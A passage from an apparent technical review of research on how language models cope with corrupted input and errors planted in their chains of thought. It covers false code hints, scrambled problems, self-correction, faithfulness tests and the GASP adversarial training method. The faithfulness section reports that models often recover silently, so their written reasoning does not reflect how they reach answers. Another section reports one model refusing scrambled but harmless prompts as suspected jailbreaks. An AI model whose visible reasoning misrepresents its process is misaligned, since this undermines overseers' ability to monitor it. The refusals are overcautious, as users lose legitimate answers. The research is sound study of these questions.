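Accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% when the models answered directly, and by 13.8% when they first reasoned step by step. Lam and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' reliance on natural-language cues. An earlier version of the paper, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reports nearly the same averages and explains how it weights them. Half the weight goes to the combined structural edits, so misleading text accounts for only part of the average drop.

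The earlier version also contains a striking comparison of reasoning models. These are their results on the 479 questions drawn from real coding problems.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Change with false hints (points) | Average reasoning tokens, clean | Average reasoning tokens, false hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
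| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

These models perform almost identically on clean programs. With a false hint, o3-mini at high effort fails more than a quarter of the questions, while DeepSeek-R1 fails almost none. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since both use roughly three times as many tokens as they do without the hint, and o3-mini does worse at high effort than at low effort. QwQ-32B does well on average but fails badly in a few cases. It ran past 32,000 tokens in 4 of the 479 cases, and in one of those it first worked out the correct output, then produced text questioning it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

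Telling models to ignore comments helped only partly. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, it scored 92.1% on the clean programs and 70.2% on those with false comments. The instruction raised the second score to 82.1%. When the model answered directly, the instruction raised its score by only two points.

False hints, such as a comment that gives the wrong output, are an unusually severe perturbation because, unlike typos, they make a false claim about the answer. Testers also plant false claims of this kind in chains of thought.

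### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 hard to read by applying 13 transformations to their text. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word, some interleave two problems, and some write the text into a grid along a zigzag path. A program can undo every transformation exactly, so the mathematics is unchanged. The prompt includes decoding instructions for the transformations that need them.

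The strongest models lost little accuracy, with average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although companies have released stronger models since. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify such text as an attempted jailbreak. A refusal is a failure for a user who wants an answer, but it isn't evidence that the model can't reason about the problem.

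Small changes in layout greatly affected scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the AIME 2024 problems when they were written in a horizontal zigzag and 65% when the zigzag was vertical. The Qwen3 model's score fell from 16% to about 1%.

Golikov and colleagues take the open models' results as a sign that the models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem, and accuracy alone doesn't show which stage went wrong. Decoding text written in a vertical zigzag is already difficult because tokens usually cover several characters. The limit of 32,000 tokens may also have contributed to the errors. Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them.

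To exclude the effect of decoding, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they got it alone. Nothing in these prompts was scrambled or false, so the disturbance came from the model's own work on the earlier problems.

### How much of a score depends on wording

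Typos and stray punctuation are closer to what people actually type. Romanou and colleagues applied such edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered Claude 4.5 Opus's accuracy from 78.6% to 75.4% and GPT-5's from 74.0% to 68.4%. Both models had to reply with a single letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

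In a separate test, Romanou and colleagues let Claude 4.5 Opus reason before answering. This raised its accuracy but only reduced its average drop under three of the most harmful word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Edits can also compound. For Qwen3-8B on the MMLU benchmark, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either did alone.

Brittlebench's main contribution is a way to separate hard questions from fragile answers. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$, including the clean one, that a model gets right, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all questions. The share of the total variance that comes from perturbations is

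$$\Pi = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

A question the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator. In the invented table above, $\bar p$ is 0.64 for both models, but $\Pi$ is 14% for A and 49% for B. The published values of $\Pi$ are roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

A high $\Pi$ can reflect guessing rather than a loss of knowledge when the wording changes. A model that is guessing may switch options after any edit, and the formula counts that as fragility. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high perturbation share on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to models having reached similar levels of competence there. For the smaller models, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

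The ranking of the six open-weight models changed in 63% of cases after a single perturbation. A drop of one or two points is often enough to swap two models with adjacent ranks, because their scores were close. On the clean questions without worked examples, three of the models averaged between 46.9% and 48.7%, and the other three between 54.8% and 58.4%. A small lead on a clean benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which model will do better on untidy questions.

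### Inside models that cope with damaged input

All these tests compare answers, but Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, looked at what happens inside a model when it gets the right answer from damaged text. They trained two small models on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then replaced some of the numbers. The models often continued the damaged sequences correctly, although they had seen none in training. Garg and Beck also studied five existing language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using questions with deleted, replaced or misspelt words or with irrelevant sentences mixed in.

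Garg and Beck used activation patching to find where the damage mattered. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. They ran the damaged input, replaced the activations at one position with those from the clean input, and measured how much the model's score for the correct next token changed.

In the first layer of the larger of the small models, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and near the end almost all the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The ready-made models showed the same general pattern. Garg and Beck conclude that repair begins at the damaged positions in early layers and its effects then spread to the rest of the text.

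The method itself partly produces the early part of this pattern. In the first layer, an undamaged position has received little information from its neighbours, so its activations are nearly the same in both runs and replacing them can't change much. Patching also supplies the clean information from outside, so it shows where that information would help but gives weaker evidence about how the model processes the question without it.

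The more practical result is that failure is partly predictable before the model writes anything. Garg and Beck trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the activations from the first block of layers at the end of the prompt. For each damaged input, the probe estimates the risk of a wrong answer. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.78. This measure is the chance that the probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half:

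$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{fail}} > s_{\text{success}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{fail}} = s_{\text{success}})$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three failures have risk scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three successes have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the failure has the higher score in 7 of the 9 failure-success pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

That is good enough to decide which inputs to check first, but not to catch most failures. When Garg and Beck flagged the riskiest 10% of inputs, they caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, depending on the model and the kind of damage. Between 58% and 77% of the flagged inputs failed.

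Some of the probe's success may come from recognising how badly damaged an input is. The 0.78 figure for the language models covers inputs with 10% to 100% of the damageable text affected, and heavier damage causes more failures. Garg and Beck ruled this explanation out for a different predictor on the small models by comparing only inputs with the same amount of damage, but the 0.78 figure has no such control. At the highest setting, deletion removes every word in the part of the prompt open to damage. The answer key stays the same, but the prompt may no longer contain enough information to work out the answer, so some of these failures are not failures of reliability.

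## Recovering without finding the error, and finding it without recovering

Recoverability depends only on the final answer, and diagnosability only on what the model writes about the wrong step, so a model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the chain of thought for the pens problem already contains "5 × 12 = 72". These are four invented continuations.

| | Answer 7 | Answer 9 |
|---|---|---|
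| Error named | "Wait, five twelves are 60. 60 − 18 = 42, and 42 ÷ 6 = 7." | "Five twelves are 60, but I have 72 here. 72 − 18 = 54, and 54 ÷ 6 = 9." |
| Error not named | "There are 60 pens. 60 − 18 = 42, and 42 ÷ 6 = 7." | "72 − 18 = 54, and 54 ÷ 6 = 9." |

A model can recover silently by going back to the question and multiplying again, without comparing its 60 with the 72 above. It can also end its chain of thought at 9 and then solve the problem from scratch while writing its reply to the user. Sometimes it reaches the right answer by luck, for example on a multiple-choice question.

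Models probably don't often name an error and then carry on with it as plainly as in the table. Evidence that a model can find an error without recovering from it usually comes from two separate tests. The model calls "5 × 12 = 72" wrong when a tester asks it to mark the line, but goes on to answer 9 when the same line is in its own chain of thought. These results show that the model can find the error, but not that it noticed the error while it was failing.

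### Recognising a bad passage and then following it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on the same passages and the same five models, all distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful passage.

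| Kind of passage | Where it came from | What it might be for the pens problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 15 handwritten passages of filler | Remarks about working step by step, with no numbers |
| Irrelevant | A model's reasoning about another question | An explanation of photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A model's reasoning about a slightly altered question | A solution for 7 packs instead of 5 |
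| Incorrect | A wrong solution by a model with 1.5 billion parameters | A solution that says 5 × 12 = 72 and ends at 9 |

In the identification test, Yang and colleagues showed the model the question and the passage and told it to give a yes-or-no verdict without solving the question. The wording of the prompt depended on the kind of passage. For an irrelevant passage, they asked whether the reasoning had solved the given question or a different one. In the recovery test, they put the passage at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue.

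The larger models identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly, but the same passages caused some of the biggest losses in accuracy when inserted into the models' own thinking. Without any inserted passage, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy. The largest relative drop was 92%, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%.

Incorrect solutions are the exception, because the models were bad at identifying them too. They were much worse at judging a wrong solution than at solving the question from scratch. They also accepted correct solutions far more often than they rejected incorrect ones, which suggests that they tend to approve any reasoning about the right question. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports a similar gap between solving problems and finding errors. Most of the models it tested do very well on grade-school problems,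 but they struggled to find errors in students' solutions even when shown the correct solution.

For irrelevant passages, the identification and recovery results differ strikingly, but the two tests are not equally hard. The identification prompt pointed to the passage and named the possible fault, while the recovery test did neither. Yang and colleagues also tested correct reasoning only with the prompt for incorrect solutions, so they had no check on false alarms for irrelevant passages. A model that always answered "a different question" would have scored 100% on those passages.

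The recovery test was also severe. The passage came before any of the model's own reasoning, and Li and Goyal found that interruptions do the most harm there. Von Recum and colleagues object that this placement makes the test resemble an attack through the prompt more than a lapse in the model's own thinking. A full-length passage may also end with a final answer, where a reasoning model would normally stop thinking.

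Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant passage was cut to a tenth of its original length, with the smallest model's accuracy 1.3 times that of the largest. The pattern also appeared in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, but it weakened as the passages got longer and disappeared at full length. Yang and colleagues say larger models have a stronger tendency to continue in line with what they are given. If so, the same tendency that makes them good at continuing text lowers their accuracy here.

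Yang and colleagues also read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model wrote that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it recovered only in its reply, where it reasoned through the real question, and in the other 5 it got the right answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the style of the passage. In 29 of the failures, the model did some self-checking, but it was checking details of the wrong problem.

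### Correcting more errors than it detects

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li (2026) studied errors that models had made themselves. Three models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions, asked whether each was correct, and, in a separate prompt, tested self-revision by asking for a corrected version.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected (%) | Corrected (%) | Corrected with a hint (%) | Corrected within three rounds (%) |
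|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |

Claude 3 Haiku flagged 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43, so it corrected at least 28 that it had accepted when asked about them. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected 45, so it left at least 92 flagged solutions uncorrected.

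The experiment is too weak to support Yin Li's conclusion that detection and correction are largely independent capabilities. The detection test contained only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's score of 81.5% could partly reflect a tendency to reject any solution. The correction prompt told the model to check each step, which may have helped it find errors it had missed before. All three models tested are older ones that answer without long thinking.

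The comparison between models is even weaker. The paper emphasizes that DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate model, had the lowest correction rate. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. Each model also had to correct a different set of errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, although the models assigned those labels themselves.

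The last column suggests how a model can correct errors without finding them. If each round were an independent attempt with the single-round success rate $c$, the share corrected within three rounds would be

$$1-(1-c)^3$$

The formula gives 64% for Claude 3 Haiku and 61% for GPT-3.5, close to the measured 60.8% and 67.9%. Repeatedly solving the problem could therefore produce most of the improvement without any error detection. For DeepSeek-Chat it gives 42%, far above the measured 20%, so that model probably repeated many of its errors.

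Newer models do better at self-revision, at least where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise all their answers, right or wrong. One task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, which is hard to solve but simple to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% and made none of its right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not measure detection separately, but we would expect this pattern if difficulty finding errors limits self-revision on hard questions.

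### Hints about where the error is

Yin Li reports that a hint about the wrong step lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. If finding the error were the obstacle, the hint should have helped. Li says that hints hurt all three models, but the paper's table shows DeepSeek-Chat rising from 5 corrections to 8. The hints also came from the models' own attempts to locate the error, so some probably pointed to the wrong step.

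Tyen and colleagues used the true locations of errors, mostly from human annotators. They deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write that step again with more randomness, generating up to eight versions to get one that differed from the original. The model then finished the solution. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from randomly chosen locations.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location (%) | Wrong answers corrected, random location (%) | Right answers lost, true location (%) | Right answers lost, random location (%) |
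|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Dyck languages | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Models corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the error as when given a random one. But on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so the claim in the paper's title that models can correct errors once they have the location is somewhat overstated.

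The two findings are compatible because the interventions were so different. In Yin Li's test, the wrong solution stayed in the context, and Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft makes new solutions more like it, even when the draft is labelled incorrect. PaLM 2's context contained neither its wrong step nor any sign that there had been one. The model only had to continue from a correct beginning, which is easier than correcting an error that is still there. A test that gave the true location but left the wrong step in place would show how much the location helps by itself.

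Tyen and colleagues simulated error locators of varying accuracy and found that, for most tasks, the gains from correction exceeded the losses once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time. They also trained a small classifier to find mistakes, but it located at most 38% of them on any task it had not seen in training. That beat PaLM 2's own attempts on four of the five tasks but was well below the 60% to 70% range.

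### Expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often write something like "Wait" or "let me check" after a disturbance. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each of the 20 sentences after an inserted passage expressed doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share of sentences expressing doubt was slightly higher in chains of thought that reached the right answer.

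Paraphrasing the reasoning had the opposite effect. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt before the continuation point to 6.8%, and the share in the models' continuations was 7.6%. These figures fit von Recum and colleagues' explanation of why paraphrasing lowered accuracy, but they don't show that the drop in doubt caused the errors.

The test of adding "Wait" is more direct, because it changes only one word. On the logic puzzles, the gains depended heavily on what came before "Wait". Each gain is the increase in the share of problems where most continuations were correct, averaged over the nine models.

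| Position of the insertion | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated opening (points) | 20.5 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Wrong step (points) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

"Wait" helped a great deal after a change of subject but hardly at all after a wrong step, perhaps because most models already recovered from a wrong step without it.

Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they ended their passages with "But wait, let me think again". Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages, and by 2 to 13 points after the others. The incorrect passages were whole wrong solutions from which the models had rarely recovered without it, so accuracy had much more room to rise. The phrase may have helped mainly by restarting reasoning that seemed finished. Even with the phrase, accuracy after these passages reached at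 most about half its undisturbed level. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 points.

A model can also express doubt without having found an error. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step that another model had written, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct". It seems to have reacted to the unfamiliar text before checking its content. In the failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model also stopped to check itself, but never checked whether it was answering the right question.

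### The same claim from another source

Models correct errors from outside more readily than the same errors in their own output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on a claim is enough to produce this difference. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's thinking and kept the tasks where the model failed to reject it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In one condition, the claim appeared only in the model's thinking. In the others, an identical copy also appeared as a message from the user, a result from a calculator tool, or an entry in the system's memory.

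A judge model counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. There were 30 tasks in each row of this selection.

| Model and task | Own thinking only (%) | From the user (%) | From a tool (%) | From memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
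| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

To test whether the copy worked only by drawing attention to the claim, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own thinking, which raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the copy apart with brackets or neutral tags that named no source brought the rate to 33–40%, well below the 70% for the memory label. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors brought it to 23.3% at most.

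Chen and colleagues explain this by what they call addressability. Training has given models much practice in responding to what users and tools say, but much less in treating a line of their own thinking as a separate claim they can reject. When someone asks such a model to audit its reasoning, it tends to redo the calculation without mentioning the wrong line.

This measure counts errors named, not problems solved. When Chen and colleagues scored final answers instead, relabelling made no significant difference, so in many cases the label seems to have turned a silent recovery into an open correction. Another of their experiments suggests that the label can also affect the answer. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim came from its own thinking, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside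 source. But when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted the claim in 70% of cases.

The effect was weaker in reasoning models. The increases for gpt-oss-20B were not statistically significant, only the memory label helped Qwen3-30B, and in a small check DeepSeek-R1 identified the error every time without relabelling. Role labels therefore explain more about ordinary chat models than about the reasoning models usually used in recoverability tests.

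### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, separately scored the conclusion of a model's thinking and its final answer. They inserted an arithmetic error from GPT-5 into the thinking and let the model finish. On GSM8K problems, three distilled R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters ended their thinking at a wrong result but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. These models corrected the error within their thinking in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking in 42.7% of cases and only in its final answer in another 20.1%.

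The GASP paper's 12% to 15% looks even lower next to these rates, which also come from GSM8K problems with false arithmetic. However, the models are different, though from the same families.

Phan and colleagues call right answers after wrong thinking hidden self-correction, and argue that the model detects the error internally. A simpler explanation is that the model ignores its thinking and solves the problem again in the reply. They tried to rule this out by hiding the question and by making the reply begin with words that tied it to the thinking, and right answers after wrong thinking still occurred. But hiding the question may not be enough, because the thinking can still contain the numbers the model needs, such as the 5 and the 12 in "5 × 12 = 72".

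Natural errors are harder to recover from than inserted ones. When the R1 models and Qwen3-4B made their own errors on GSM8K, they still reached the right final answer in only about 5% to 11% of cases. Phan and colleagues take this rarity as a sign that models don't use their critical ability without an inserted error. Problem difficulty seems at least as likely a reason, since a model that has just failed a problem unaided will often fail it again.

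To look for an internal signal, Phan and colleagues recorded the models' activations while they wrote correct final answers, once after sound thinking and once after corrupted thinking. The average difference gives a direction in the space of activations,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(h_{\text{corrupted}}(q) - h_{\text{sound}}(q)\right)$$

where $h(q)$ is the average activation over the answer to question $q$, and $n$ is the number of questions. They call $v$ the critique vector. When they translated it into the vocabulary of the models, words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly" ranked near the top.

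They then either added $v$ to the models' activations or subtracted it while the models worked. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to almost 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also raised all four models' scores at locating errors in the given solutions of ProcessBench by about 5 points. So the same internal change affected both recovery and diagnosis, though by different amounts. Part of the effect may be a general readiness to doubt, because adding $v$ sometimes also made models, Qwen3-4B in particular, reject sound solutions more often.

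### Silent recovery and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One standard test of faithfulness is almost identical to a recoverability test. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced one sentence of a model's reasoning with a mistaken version, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer changed. They count an unchanged answer as evidence that the model had settled on it regardless of the written reasoning, whereas a recoverability test would count it as evidence that the model had recovered from the mistake.

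The score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the mistake. It was 0.52 for algebra word problems and 0.07 for easy science questions. The model got 96% of the science questions right without a chain of thought, so it rarely needed one to answer correctly.

If a model continues from "5 × 12 = 72" and still answers 7, the result is a success on a recoverability test but evidence on the faithfulness test that the model didn't rely on its written reasoning. The answer alone isn't enough to support either conclusion. A model that writes "wait, that should be 60" has clearly taken the error into account, but it looks unfaithful by this measure because its answer doesn't change. A model that never used its written reasoning would look perfectly robust. Lanham and colleagues don't treat any one of their tests as conclusive. They also report that larger models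 gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks, which better error correction could partly explain.

Telling these cases apart requires reading what the model writes after the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of word problems. They changed a number in a correct chain of thought and called a recovery to the right answer faithful if the model explicitly identified the error, and unfaithful if it did not mention it.

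All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1, but the type of recovery differed. GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent recoveries, while Claude 3 Opus made many more silent recoveries and slightly fewer open corrections. Adding typing errors to the earlier text had similarly mixed effects. Prompting the models to notice and fix mistakes increased open corrections in all three, but overall recovery rose only slightly for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and not detectably for Llama 3.

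Recovery also depended on the kind of error. GPT-4 recovered most often when the changed number had already appeared correctly, as when "12 pens" in the question becomes "13 pens" in the reasoning. It recovered less often from a wrong result like 5 × 12 = 61, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. These differences were larger for open corrections than for silent ones, which makes sense if open correction relies on comparing two pieces of text and silent recovery relies on working the answer out again.

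Yee and colleagues conclude that two distinct mechanisms are at work. Their results do show that the two kinds of recovery respond differently to the same change. But in Llama 3, a larger error increased both kinds, contrary to their summary's claim that whatever increased one decreased the other. They labelled every continuation by hand because they could not build an accurate automatic labeller.

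## What training on corrupted reasoning changes

A model can practise recovering from errors if training inserts errors into its chain of thought and rewards it for still answering correctly. The largest reported gains come from Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP). Li and colleagues report that GASP raised R1-Qwen-1.5B's recoverability from 12.4% to 95.6% on problems the model could already solve. Simpler methods have produced much smaller gains, and a model trained with one of them benefited less from correct reasoning in its context.

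### How GASP works

GASP gives one model two roles. As the polluter, the model edits a correct chain of thought so that the rest goes wrong. As the agent, it has to reach the right answer anyway. Training goes through these steps:

1. Take 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set and keep those that the untrained model solves four times out of four.
2. Have the model solve one of these problems, and cut its correct chain of thought at 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
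3. Show the polluter the next 10% or so of the chain and have it return an edited version that contains an error.
4. Put the edited passage in place of the original and let the agent continue from there. The agent's prompt is the usual one, with no warning about errors.
5. Give the agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Give the polluter the reverse.
6. Update the agent for five steps, then the polluter for five steps, and repeat.

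In the pens problem, the agent gets a reward if it still answers 7 after the polluter inserts the false step "5 × 12 = 72". Both roles learn by comparing attempts within a group, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, but each group has 64 attempts instead of R1-Zero's 16.

The prompt requires the polluter to produce a false equation, but the polluter's reward depends only on whether the agent fails. The polluter could therefore also earn the reward with an edit that makes the agent exceed the 1,024-token limit.

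Li and colleagues also give the agent repairs to imitate. They show the model the original passage next to the corrupted one and ask for one to four sentences that correct the error, such as "Wait, five twelves are 60, so 42 pens remain." Training then makes this repair more probable when the model sees only the corrupted passage. The agent's full objective is

$$J_{\text{agent}} = J_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \log \pi(w_{\text{fix}} \mid q, c, w_{\text{poll}})$$

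where $J_{\text{outcome}}$ rewards right answers, $q$ is the question, $c$ the part of the chain before the cut, $w_{\text{poll}}$ the corrupted passage and $w_{\text{fix}}$ the repair. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.07, or 0.04 for Qwen3-8B, and falls to zero towards the end of training. The method needs no human labels and no stronger model.

### Why rewards alone may not be enough

If all 64 continuations give wrong answers, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. When each continuation recovers with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of $G$ contains at least one success is

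$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With $G = 64$, a recovery rate of 0.1% gives a 6% chance of at least one success, a rate of 1% gives 47%, and a rate of 12% gives over 99.9%.

In Li and colleagues' own test, the untrained models recover 12% to 15% of the time, although they say that the untrained agent almost never recovers. That rate would give about eight successes in an average group. If successes really are scarce in training, most groups must have fewer than that.

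Some corrupted passages may be much harder to recover from than others. Suppose a model always recovers from 12% of them and recovers from the rest once in a thousand attempts. Its average recovery rate is about 12%, but 12% of the groups succeed throughout, 83% fail throughout, and only about 5% contain both outcomes. Training may also be harder than the test, because the test uses GPT-5's edits of solutions to grade-school problems, while training uses harder problems and a polluter that learns which edits cause failure. The scarcity can't have been total, though, because R1-Qwen-1.5B's recoverability rose to 34.4% even without repairs to imitate.

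A group with one success also teaches much less than a group with several. With one success in 64, that continuation gets an advantage of +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13, so the update depends heavily on whatever the one continuation happened to say. For a group with $k$ successes, Li and colleagues derive the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\text{SNR}^2(k) = \frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}{V_1/k + V_0/(G-k)}$$

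where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average directions in which successes and failures push the model's parameters, and $V_1$ and $V_0$ measure how much those directions vary. If the two variances are equal, going from one success to eight makes the squared ratio about seven times as large.

The GASP paper illustrates the benefit of imitation with a maze. A small program first learned a route from one starting point to the goal, and then had to reach the same goal from a misleading corridor. When it was rewarded only for arriving, it wandered for a long time and partly forgot the original route. When it also imitated its own successful returns to the route, it learned quickly and kept the old skill. The comparison is loose because the maze program had to find its own way back before it had anything to imitate, whereas in GASP the model writes its repairs with the correct passage in view.

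Li and colleagues use the model's own repairs because the model gives them a higher probability than GPT-5's repairs of similar length. They derive that imitating a repair $w$ in the corrupted context $s$ raises the chance of success by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\omega\,\pi(w \mid s)\,\lVert\nabla \log \pi(w \mid s)\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ and $\omega$ set the size of the update. Other things being equal, a repair that is already more probable should therefore help more. But a 40-token repair whose tokens each have a probability of 60% has a total probability of about one in a billion, so the gain in this formula is minute. Imitation probably works mainly by making many similar repairs more likely as well, and the derivation assumes that this effect is small.

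### Scores before and after GASP

Li and colleagues tested recovery on GSM8K, using GPT-5 to corrupt the reasoning. They tested diagnosis on MR-GSM8K, where the model has to name the first wrong step and explain the error. Each table cell gives the percentages before and after training, and "solved" means the clean-solved subset.

| Model | Recoverability, solved | Recoverability, full set | MR-GSM8K, solved | MR-GSM8K, full set |
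|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 → 95.6 | 9.8 → 78.5 | 12.1 → 87.4 | 4.5 → 43.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 → 98.6 | 10.2 → 79.7 | 13.8 → 90.2 | 6.2 → 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 → 98.2 | 8.9 → 81.2 | 15.4 → 92.8 | 10.7 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 → 98.7 | 7.2 → 85.7 | 18.2 → 95.1 | 16.2 → 72.7 |

Reliability also rose. On perturbed versions of solved GSM8K problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B rose from 25.6% to 94.3%. On perturbed CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 22.1% to 96.3%.

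GASP rewards only recovery, yet all three scores improved. The repairs may explain part of the gain in diagnosis, since the model is prompted to point out the mistake before correcting it. This gives the agent some practice at naming errors, though not at grading finished solutions.

The gains in diagnosis are much smaller on the full set than on solved problems. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 43.7% on the full set, half of its 87.4% on solved problems, so solved problems can make up at most half of the set. If they made up 40%, the model would score about 15% on the rest. On MR-Ben's coding problems, it scored 82.1% on solved problems but 16.9% overall. After training, the model finds errors mainly in solutions to problems it could have solved itself.

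The MR-GSM8K score also counts only faulty solutions, and Li and colleagues don't report how many sound solutions the trained models accept. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the models got better at telling faulty solutions from sound ones or just became more likely to call any solution faulty.

The recoverability test has a different problem in that it closely resembles the training. GPT-5 wrote the test corruptions and none of the training ones, but the cut positions and the length of the corrupted passage were the same in both. The paper doesn't test the trained models on off-topic digressions like those of Li and Goyal.

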